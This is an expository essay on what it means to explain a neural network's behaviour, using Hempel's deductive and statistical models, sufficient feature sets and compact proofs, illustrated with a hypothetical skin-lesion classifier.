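# What it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, and whether such explanations depend on the explainer's knowledge

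## What is being explained, and four ways an explanation could depend on knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from many numbers that a training procedure adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer writes. These networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and produce text. Researchers often ask why a network behaves as it does. Some answer with a proof from the numbers or with statistics. Others generalise from past behaviour, make a rough estimate or trace the mechanism inside the network.

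Philosophers of science call the fact to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) gives the stock example of a broken window, where the explanandum is that the window shattered and the explanans is that someone threw a rock at it. The explainer is whoever gives or uses the explanation, which may be a person, a research community or another program. Philosophers have long disputed whether what counts as an explanation depends on the explainer's knowledge. Carl Hempel held that statistical explanations exist only relative to a state of knowledge, and several later philosophers rejected this. Neural networks raise the question unusually sharply, because people can know every number inside one and still say they cannot explain it.

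### What a network is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a network as layers of connected nodes, called neurons, with a weight for the strength of each connection. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output is called the neuron's activation. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With this function, inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.3, the sum is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5.

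The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A basic layer turns a list of numbers *h* into σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the biases and σ is the fixed function. A network is a chain of these layers, usually with some variations. Once training has set the weights (a term that usually includes the biases), the network is a mathematical function, with one output for each input.

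A hypothetical network screens photographs of skin lesions. It takes the colour of every pixel as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the lesion as malignant if the score is above 0.5. The developers trained it on several thousand images that doctors had labelled benign or malignant. Some of the images show violet ink, because surgeons draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove. In this collection, the inked lesions are malignant more often than the rest.

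The ink example has a real counterpart: *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which surgical markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores. The markings cut its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly leaves unflagged, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Rulers, gel bubbles and coloured markers also appear in the ISIC archive, a public collection that many developers use for training. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* warns that they can create false correlations.

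Training starts from random weights. The algorithm runs a small batch of images through the network, compares the scores with the doctors' labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, and then the weights stay fixed.

### Where chance comes in

When a clinic uses the finished lesion classifier, the same image and the same arithmetic normally give the same score. A language model's network outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software often picks among them using a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself a deterministic program. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that the model is therefore still a deterministic function if the generator's state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed.

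Rounding is a subtler source of variation. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test program that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets identical bits every time. The results change when a server processes a different number of requests together, because the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. A user cannot see the other requests, so the answers seem to vary at random, even though nothing is random given everything the server received. "Random" here is plainly relative to what someone can see, which nobody finds troubling, but it is much less clear whether "explains" could work the same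 way.

Training involves more chance. The starting weights are random, and so usually is the order of the images. Developers may also distort images at random or switch off random neurons during training. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports that Pham and colleagues found such choices could shift a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes retraining an image generator 24 times with all of these random draws fixed, so that only hardware rounding differed between runs. It concludes that the intended draws, not the rounding, drove the variation in quality scores. That may not hold for every network. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a very different final model.

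Developers can remove even this randomness. The training method in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) uses fixed starting weights, a fixed data order and deterministic operations, so separate runs produce exactly the same network. Developers introduce most of the randomness in training deliberately, because it is useful.

### Three explananda

"Why does the classifier do that?" can ask for at least three different things.

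We can ask why the network produced one output on one input. For example, why did it give a score of 0.93 to a photograph of a mole that turned out to be harmless?

The question can be about a regularity across inputs, such as why the scores over thousands of photographs are higher where there is ink. An answer has to cover photographs nobody has taken yet, and it may leave out most of what is specific to any one photograph.

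Or it can ask why training produced such a network. The explanation will probably mention the data, in which ink and malignancy went together, and the algorithm, which adjusts weights to use whatever lowers the error. Researchers also ask the far more general question of why many networks do well on new cases, even though they have so many adjustable weights relative to their training examples that one would expect them to fit the examples and fail on anything new. Räz (2024) found several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer.

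An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. The association between ink and malignancy in the training data helps explain why the network responds to ink, but not why it gave a score of 0.93 to a photograph without any. The training data also don't fully determine the resulting network. The experiments in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied only the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on familiar kinds of input stayed the same, but on unfamiliar kinds it often differed by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. Two lesion classifiers could therefore be trained on the same photographs, pass the same tests, and still perform differently at a clinic with a different camera. The training data would then explain at best part of why the clinic's classifier behaves as it does.

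Räz proposes classifying explanations by which part of machine learning they explain and which part they use to explain it. A heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a score explains an output using the trained model alone. A theory of why networks perform well on new cases may also need to include the training procedure.

### Describing, predicting and justifying

"The score was 0.93, and the fortieth neuron in the last layer had an activation of 2.1" is a description. It may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the score was 0.93, and adding the activations of the other neurons would not obviously explain it either.

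Prediction is easier to mistake for explanation. A copy of the classifier predicts every score of the original without error, but knowing that the copy also gave 0.93 doesn't explain why the original did. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, make the point with AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold2 solved a prediction problem that had been open for half a century, but it did not reveal the mechanism by which proteins fold.

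People who know that a remedy works, but not why, may be unable to explain its failures. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cure scurvy. The British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and no one could say why. Boiling or storage in copper had made the sailors' lemon juice much less effective, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute. People understood these failures only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

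Justifying an output means giving reasons to think it correct or to act on it. Suppose the classifier flags another lesion and a biopsy then confirms cancer. The biopsy justifies treating the patient, but it doesn't explain why the network flagged the lesion, which may have been because of the ink. European data protection rules refer to a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm, but Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, argue that the people affected mostly want the reasons that justify the decision. They add that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the decision came about.

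### The puzzle

Anyone with a computer and the lesion classifier's file can read every weight and replay every multiplication from the photograph to the output of 0.93, stopping to inspect any step. No measurements are missing, as they might be for a meteorologist who cannot explain a storm. Yet researchers say they do not know why networks much like this one, and far larger ones, behave as they do.

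Beisbart and Räz write that even scientists who know all the parameters do not understand a network's dynamics, because its many neurons interact in ways too complex to match to features that people recognise in the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a specific output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that when a system summarises a document "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses the words it does.

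Some researchers now think this is too pessimistic. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most individual neurons even in very large models. By contrast, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story. The two sides disagree about how much researchers have understood so far, but neither thinks that having the weights is enough, and even Cammarata needed months of study.

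Erasmus and colleagues hold that network outputs already have explanations by the usual philosophical standards, for example causal ones, and that these are merely very hard to understand. Beisbart and Räz object that computer scientists would not work so hard to find explanations if they already had them, and that no such explanation is available to interpret. The objection fairly describes how computer scientists talk, but it does not settle the matter, since an explanation might exist even if no one has written it down or could follow it. Whether that is possible depends on what an explanation is, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats what qualifies as an explanation of a network as an open question.

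### Four kinds of dependence

People who say that explanation "depends on what you know" may mean any of four things, and three of them are fairly tame.

What people know affects which questions they ask. A patient asks why the network flagged this mole and not the one beside it, while an engineer who already knows about the ink asks why training left the network sensitive to ink. They need different answers because they asked different questions. Räz regards this dependence as reasonable, provided that the facts determine the answer once the question is clear. If someone asks for the smallest change to a photograph that would remove the flag, the answer depends only on facts about the network.

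What people know also affects which explanation they accept. A hospital might accept that ink caused the 0.93 until a technician digitally erases the ink and the score doesn't change. The explanation was wrong from the start, and only the hospital's opinion of it changed. Accepting a wrong explanation is a practical risk. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each, so that they could check explanation methods against the right answer. A widely used method, which looks for directions in the activations that correspond to human concepts, identified the feature in 11 of the 16.

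People also differ in which answers they understand. An engineer follows a page of matrix algebra about the classifier, while a dermatologist gets nothing from it. This seems to be a difference between the readers that doesn't affect how much the page explains. But Räz denies that a model's entire history, including all its data and every training step, would explain an output, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. This implies that an explanation must be graspable, at least in principle.

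The remaining claim, and the disputed one, is that explanation itself must be defined by reference to someone's knowledge. This is called epistemic relativity. Suppose a nurse knows that the classifier flags 95% of inked photographs, and that this photograph shows ink. On a view like Hempel's, those facts can explain the flag relative to what the nurse knows. Then the nurse notices a ruler in the photograph and learns that the classifier flags only 10% of photographs with both ink and a ruler. The original facts are still true and, unlike in the hospital's case, nobody has made a mistake, but those facts no longer explain the flag relative to what the nurse now knows.

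Anyone who explains the flag by a percentage, but denies that the explanation depends on what anybody knows, has to say which percentage is the right one without mentioning anybody's knowledge. Many people find it hard to believe that the explanation depends on knowledge, because the arithmetic that led to the flag was over before the nurse looked at the picture, so whatever explained the flag seems to have been there already.

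## Explaining an output by deriving it from the weights

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological or D-N model. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a steel ball that moves across a flat table. Magnets attract ferrous metals, steel is ferrous, and someone has brought a magnet close to the ball, so the ball moves.

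In general, laws L₁, …, Lₙ and statements of particular facts C₁, …, Cₘ make up the explanans, and E, the explanandum, is the conclusion. The model sets four conditions:

- E follows deductively from the laws and the particular facts.
- The deduction would fail without the laws.
- The premises have empirical content, so observation could in principle count against them.
- The premises are true.

None of these conditions refers to what anyone knows. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, but decided against it because an argument could then stop being an explanation when new evidence came in. Erasmus and colleagues are less strict when they write that explainability depends on "our background theories and evidence", since the D-N model doesn't require anyone to hold those theories or have that evidence.

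The D-N model could still depend on the explainer's knowledge because it requires laws. Hempel required laws to be general in form, which is a matter of logic, but philosophers have never agreed on what else separates a law from a coincidence that holds everywhere. Nelson Goodman thought it depended partly on which generalisations people had relied on in the past. On a view like his, what counts as a D-N explanation would depend indirectly on explainers.

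### What plays the part of the law

The weights, bias, inputs and fixed function of the neuron in the previous section let us deduce that its activation was 0.5. Replaying the lesion classifier on a photograph is a chain of such deductions that ends with the score of 0.93.

Erasmus and colleagues think this is a D-N explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms, and that agreed with experts 90% of the time once a hospital had put it to use. The pixel values are the particular facts. The lawlike premises say how the weights produce the output, and that the software picks the most probable class. (They also list the output value among the premises. It has to come out, or the argument assumes what it is supposed to derive.)

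Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that weights cannot be laws. Hempel denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law, and a network's weights are such a list. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out the explanation. The weights are among the particular facts used in the deduction, as the moon's mass is when an astronomer deduces the time of an eclipse.

From the arithmetic alone, we can work out which score the function assigns to the photograph, but not what the clinic's computer displayed. To deduce that, we also need a law such as "a working computer of this type outputs whatever its program's arithmetic gives". This law is general and empirical, and it holds because of the physics of transistors. But the same law explains every output of every program, and the deduction includes no law specifically about ink and lesions.

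Páez's two other objections are weaker. The first is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. That is a good reason not to infer the weights from the data, but the developers can read them from the file. If a company keeps the file secret, outsiders cannot check the premises, but the D-N model does not require that they can, as long as the premises are true. The second objection is that the network's nonlinear steps make it impossible to connect the weights with features of the input in any way we can follow. This may well be true, but the D-N model does not require an explanation to give us understanding.

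Páez also suspects that the claim "networks are explainable" is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown. The D-N version of the claim is nearly trivial for a deterministic program. This doesn't carry over to I-S explanation, Hempel's statistical counterpart to the D-N model, because it uses probabilities instead of deduction.

### Whether complexity makes a difference

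Erasmus and colleagues use the D-N model, among others, to defend the broader claim that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. If we replace one law with several that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows, even if the deduction then has ten million premises. On this view, calls for "explainable AI" are mostly calls for explanations that are easier to understand.

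Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts this for the D-N model but points out that complexity does matter on Philip Kitcher's theory, which holds that science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, used repeatedly. Newton's laws, for example, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. Deriving the mammogram network's output takes a premise for every weight, and those premises yield only ratings of breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that the network gives no unifying explanation.

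Joining all the weights into one enormous premise and counting it as one would not help. Prasetya calls this gerrymandering, and the same move causes problems for the proofs discussed below.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is a worse explanation, but still an explanation. They add that AI research has unifying patterns of its own, such as gradient descent, the step-by-step training method that produced the lesion classifier. The second point is fair, although gradient descent helps explain where the weights came from more than why the score is 0.93. The example of a flagpole raises a difficulty for the first point.

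### The flagpole and the pills

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. That deduction meets all four conditions too, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The example goes back to Sylvain Bromberger.

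Networks have flagpoles too. Suppose we know that the neuron's activation was 0.5 and its second input was 0.2, and we want the first input, *x*. The weights were 2 and −1, and the bias was −0.3. Since the activation is positive, it equals the sum, so 2*x* − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5 and *x* = 0.5. The weights and the law are the same as before. But if *x* is the brightness of a pixel, it was 0.5 because of the light that reached the camera, and nothing the neuron did afterwards explains it. (Had the activation been 0, we could have deduced only that the sum was not positive. Most networks lose information in this way, so we can seldom run them backwards all the way, but one reversible step is enough for the counterexample.)

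Kitcher excluded the deduction of a pole's height from its shadow because it does not belong to the most unifying set of arguments. If derivations from less unifying sets also explain, as Erasmus and Brunet say, then the shadow's length does explain the pole's height. They could accept this, but few others would.

Wesley Salmon's counterexample is a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he will not. The generalisation is true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

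For a network version, suppose the lesion classifier flags every photograph that has a certain pattern of ink. Then it also flags every photograph that has both this ink and a hospital logo in the corner. We can deduce the flag on such a photograph from this second generalisation, even if the logo has no effect on the score. A complete replay has the same fault on a larger scale, because it includes every neuron whose activation made no difference to the flag.

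Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone casts a spell on salt and the salt then dissolves in water. They say that mentioning the spell makes a good explanation worse, but it remains an explanation, whereas "all and only hexed salt dissolves" is no explanation because it conflicts with what we know about salt. "All hexed salt dissolves" is an awkward case between these two, because it is true and is enough for the deduction.

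Someone who knew every fact about the pole, the pills and the neuron would still reject these deductions as explanations. The counterexamples are therefore a reason to add a condition about causes or relevance to the D-N model, but not a condition about the explainer.

### Features that guarantee the output

Computer scientists have developed a kind of deductive explanation that removes irrelevant premises. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of input features as sufficient if every permitted input that agrees with the actual input on those features gets the same classification. The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is minimal if no part of it is sufficient, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer features.

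Take a toy lesion classifier that looks at three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent: ink, an irregular border and uneven colour. Its score is 4 × ink + 2 × border + 2 × colour − 3, and it flags the lesion if the score is 0 or more. A photograph with all three features scores 5. To see what guarantees the flag, hold some features fixed and let the others take their worst values:

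| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Is the flag guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 1 | Yes |
| Border | −1 | No |
| Colour | −1 | No |
| Border and colour | 1 | Yes |

There are two minimal explanations, then: "there is ink" and "the border is irregular and the colour is uneven". The first is the smallest.

Such explanations clearly have the D-N form. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that the rules encoding the model, together with the chosen feature values, entail the prediction. "This classifier flags every permitted input that has ink" is also a real generalisation, unlike a list of weights, although it covers only one network. The explanation omits the hospital logo because the ink guarantees the flag without it.

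But a feature can guarantee an output without making a difference to it. The ink is the smallest explanation of the flag, yet erasing the ink would lower the score from 5 to 1 and the flag would stay. This explanation could easily mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the ink caused the flag.

Which explanation someone finds can depend on the order in which they try to drop features. The usual algorithm begins with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as the flag remains guaranteed. It ends with border and colour if it tries to drop ink first, but with ink if it tries border and then colour. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Their method avoids the problem by discarding many features at once. What the explainer knows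 here affects only which sufficient set they find, not whether that set is sufficient.

The range of permitted inputs matters more. If every lesion in the range that has an irregular border also has uneven colour, the border alone guarantees the flag, because the score cannot fall below 1. If the range contains only the actual photograph, the empty set of features is enough to guarantee the flag. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore define an explanation relative to an input, a range around it and the property to preserve.

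Changing the range of photographs is usually harmless, because it only changes the question. It becomes a problem if we define the range as the photographs that could turn up as far as the explainer knows. A dermatologist who learned of a rare lesion with an irregular border and even colour would then lose an explanation, even though the classifier had not changed.

An explanation can look sufficient without guaranteeing the output. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* describes a model (a set of decision trees, not a network) that classifies a pit viper as a reptile. A popular sampling-based method explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model classifies toads as amphibians. The logical method returned six conditions that do guarantee "reptile": no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. On two of the five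 datasets reported, over 99% of the sampling method's explanations failed to guarantee the output, though on another only 3% failed. This test is strict because it covers every possible combination of features, while the sampling method is designed only to be right near the case in question.

Guarantees can require a lot of computation. To find a smallest sufficient set for an ordinary network, a program may have to solve exponentially many verification problems, each already hard. The task is much easier for networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature, but Refaeli and colleagues prove that once small groups of features can interact, the worst case is as hard as for any network. In February 2026, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* stated that the verification these methods depend on did not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Boumazouza and colleagues obtained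 explanations for a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, using cautious approximations. Their sets still guarantee the output but may contain features that an exact method would drop.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

So far we have considered how to explain a single output. Hempel and Oppenheim also dealt mostly with single events, and as Páez recalls, they wrote that explaining laws "presents peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present". One problem is that we can deduce any law from itself combined with an unrelated law. Kepler's laws follow from Kepler's laws together with Boyle's law about gases, but this deduction explains nothing about planets. Explaining a regularity in a network's behaviour by deduction therefore requires a way to tell deductions that explain from those that don't.

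Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested judging a proof by its length and by how much it establishes. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Each proof combined a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a percentage with a mathematical argument that any network's accuracy is at least the percentage calculated from its weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

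| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Best-performing sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

Brute force means running the network on every input. The cubic proof uses the network's design to check fewer cases. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them, so the proof needs on the order of 64³ checks instead of 64⁴. The sub-cubic proofs also use the researchers' findings about the mechanism, that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The difference in computation grows with the size of the task. For the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about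 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

Shorter proofs guarantee less because they save work by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about each. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two components of a score share a feature. They contribute −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the total is always 1. Taking the worst case of each component separately gives −4, because it lets the same feature be 0 and 1 at once. In a network with many components such errors add up, and Gross and colleagues found that the resulting guarantee could be worthless even where the actual errors were small. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, though such estimates would no longer be proofs.

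Across all 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding of the mechanism gave looser guarantees. Their proofs were also much shorter, so the looser guarantees don't by themselves show that understanding is unhelpful. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter where the researchers' simplified account of the network matched it more closely.

Later work used such proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given conflicting accounts of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not turn either account into a useful guarantee that took less computation than brute force. Their own account gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed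 at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, so their account of those networks may be incomplete.

People had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers as combinations of one shared list of features. In a small story-writing model, the method gave informative bounds for single layers, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

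### Whether shorter proofs explain more

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the efficiency of a compact proof as a measure of its simplicity. This fits the intuition that a brute-force proof explains the least, even though it establishes the most. But length cannot be the only standard, because "the accuracy is at least 0%" has a very short proof. One proof is clearly better than another if it is shorter and guarantees at least as high an accuracy. If it is shorter but guarantees a lower accuracy, as the cubic proof does compared with brute force, ranking the two requires a judgement about how much extra length each additional percentage point of guaranteed accuracy justifies.

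A proof's length also depends on the language it is written in, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. In resolution, a standard logical system, proofs that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among *n* holes grow exponentially with *n*, while other systems have proofs that grow far more slowly. In another example of Prasetya's gerrymandering, someone could even add the true statement "this network is right on 99.92% of inputs" as an axiom and prove it in one line, but the proof would explain nothing.

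The length of a proof can depend on the language we measure it in without depending on what anyone knows. Once we agree to count arithmetic operations on a standard machine, as Gross and colleagues do, nobody's beliefs can change the length of a proof, or the length of the shortest proof, even if nobody ever finds it. It is harder to justify counting that way. Gross and colleagues sensibly leave the mathematical argument out of the length, because it is much shorter than the list of weights and applies to every network of the same design. But if we also left out any theorem that mathematicians already knew, a proof that used a long theorem would become shorter on the day they learned it. If shorter proofs explain more, the proof would also explain more from that day on, although neither it nor the network had changed.

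## Hempel's statistical explanations and why he tied them to a state of knowledge

We can explain why a classifier flagged a photograph by saying that the photograph shows a ruler and that the classifier flags nearly all photographs with rulers. The flag doesn't follow deductively from these premises, because some photographs with rulers aren't flagged. Doctors explain recoveries in this way, and physicists use the half-life of a radioactive element to explain how much of it remains. Hempel developed a model of such explanations in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), to go with his D-N model. Within three years he had concluded that, unlike D-N explanations, they count as explanations only relative to what somebody accepts.

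### The model and its two probabilities

An inductive-statistical or I-S explanation, in its simplest form, looks like this:

```
p(G, F) = r
Fi
==========  [r]
Gi
```

*F* is a class of cases, *G* is an outcome and *i* is the case we want to explain. Suppose that 95% of people with a streptococcal infection recover quickly if they take penicillin. Jones had such an infection and took penicillin, so we could expect, with probability .95, that Jones would recover quickly. The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. The probability *r* has to be close to 1, but Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), thought any exact minimum, such as .8, would be arbitrary.

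The letter *r* appears twice, with different meanings. In the first line it is a statistical probability, which relates two kinds of event and which we learn about by observation. It is not a count of past cases, since a perfectly regular four-sided die destroyed before its first throw still had a probability of 1/4 of landing on a given side. Similarly, "the classifier flags 90% of photographs with rulers" has to be a claim about what it would do with any such photographs, not a tally of last month's.

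The *r* in square brackets is an inductive probability, which measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Hempel set it equal to the statistical probability, in keeping with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that an inductive probability is a fair rate for a bet. If all you know is that 95% of *F*s are *G* and that *i* is an *F*, you should be willing to stake 19 to win 1 on *i* being *G*.

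Hempel pointed out that "almost certain" is short for "almost certain relative to these premises", so we cannot detach it from them and conclude simply that Jones was almost certain to recover. Likewise, the conclusion of a deduction is certain only relative to its premises.

Some philosophers denied that statistical laws could explain a single event. Michael Scriven complained that an event can "rattle around inside a network of statistical laws". Hempel replied that this view would rule out too much of science. For example, radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so after 7.64 days a 10-milligram sample will almost certainly have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams. Another outcome is logically possible, but physicists still regard the half-life as explaining the result.

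### True premises for opposite conclusions

The model's main difficulty is clearest in an example from Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*. Jones has caught the malaria parasite. Jones has also inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent, which protects strongly against the disease. Suppose that 90% of people with the parasite develop malaria, and that 95% of people with the sickle-cell trait do not. We can now give two arguments:

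- The infection argument: 90% of infected people develop malaria, and Jones is infected, so it was to be expected (.9) that Jones would develop malaria.
- The trait argument: 95% of people with the trait do not develop malaria, and Jones has the trait, so it was to be expected (.95) that Jones would not.

All the premises are true and both probabilities are high. The arguments don't contradict each other, since each probability is relative to its own premises. But if both arguments are explanatory, we have an explanation of Jones's malaria and an equally good one of Jones's good health.

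Hempel showed how to construct such a rival for almost any statistical explanation. In Jones's case, one can use the class of patients who either match Jones's exact height, age, weight and blood pressure at the onset of the streptococcus infection or failed to recover. Jones belongs to this class, but hardly anyone else matches Jones on all of these measures, so nearly everyone in the class failed to recover.

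Hempel came to distinguish two forms of the problem. Ontic ambiguity means that true premises exist for two I-S arguments with contradictory conclusions, whether or not anyone knows those premises. Epistemic ambiguity means that somebody accepts the premises of two such arguments, whether or not the premises are true. To define epistemic ambiguity, Hempel represented a "knowledge situation" by the set *K* of all the sentences that a person or group accepts, some of which may be false. In 1965 he took the group to be the scientific community at a given time. As an idealisation, he assumed that *K* is consistent, includes probability theory and contains every logical consequence of its sentences.

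D-N explanations have neither problem. If all *F*s are *G* and no *H*s are, then nothing can be both an *F* and an *H*. More generally, true premises never entail contradictory conclusions, because both conclusions would then be true. A consistent *K* also cannot contain premises that entail contradictory conclusions.

### Why it isn't enough to know what happened

We normally ask for an explanation of an event only once we know that it has happened. A simple solution is therefore to require that *K* contain the outcome. If *K* contains the sentence that Jones developed malaria, it cannot also contain the sentence that Jones did not, so at most one of the two arguments is an explanation relative to *K*.

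Hempel adopted this condition but did not think it removed the problem. Suppose Jones falls ill and the doctors cite the infection. They would have to admit that if Jones had stayed well, they could have explained that just as readily by the trait. Hempel thought an explanation must show that the event was to be expected given the laws, and doctors who could explain either outcome equally readily have not shown this about the one that occurred.

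He also considered disqualifying an argument whenever *K* contains the premises of a conflicting one, but this rule is too strict. Suppose researchers find that 95% of people with both the trait and the parasite stay well. They can now make a third argument that Jones was likely to stay well. This combined argument uses everything relevant that they know about Jones, but the rule would disqualify it merely because *K* still contains the premises of the infection argument.

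### The requirement of maximal specificity

Hempel's solution was to compare probabilities in narrower classes. An argument from *p*(*G*, *F*) = *r* and *Fi* meets the requirement of maximal specificity if, for every class *F*₁ that according to *K* is part of *F* and contains *i*, *K* also contains a law *p*(*G*, *F*₁) = *r*₁, where *r*₁ equals *r* unless the law is a theorem of probability theory. Without this exception, no explanation of a known event would pass. If *K* contains the fact that Jones stayed well, it also implies that Jones is among the people with the trait who stayed well, and in that class the probability of staying well is trivially 1.

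Here is how the three arguments fare when *K* contains all their premises and nothing else of interest:

| Argument | Its conclusion and probability | Probability of that conclusion among infected people with the trait | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Malaria, .9 | .05 | No |
| Trait | No malaria, .95 | .95 | Yes |
| Combined | No malaria, .95 | .95 | Yes |

The trait argument meets the requirement without including the infection, because the infection makes no difference to people with the trait. The combined argument includes the infection and also meets the requirement. The requirement therefore allows irrelevant detail, such as the position of the moon when someone strikes a match, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. The birth control pills raise much the same problem for the D-N model.

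If Jones falls ill anyway, as 5% of infected people with the trait do, the illness has no I-S explanation relative to this *K*, because the infection argument fails the requirement and no other argument makes the illness probable. This follows from Hempel's view that explaining an event means showing it was to be expected, though it seems harsh, since the parasite surely had something to do with the illness.

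The radon example shows that the requirement matters even when an event is truly random. Physicists may know a sample's temperature and pressure, but according to their theory these do not affect decay, so the half-life still explains the final weight. Suppose, though, that someone weighed the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams. The weight would then fall below 2.6 milligrams only if there were an improbable burst of decay. Hempel concluded that the half-life alone would no longer explain the result for anyone who knew of the weighing.

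### How strongly to believe it and how well it is explained

Maximal specificity resembles the older requirement of total evidence, which says that whoever applies inductive logic must take into account all the available evidence. When Hempel first noticed the ambiguity, in 1945, he asked Carnap about it, and Carnap replied that it came from ignoring this requirement. Hempel accepted this answer in 1962. Given the same evidence, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so they cannot both be high.

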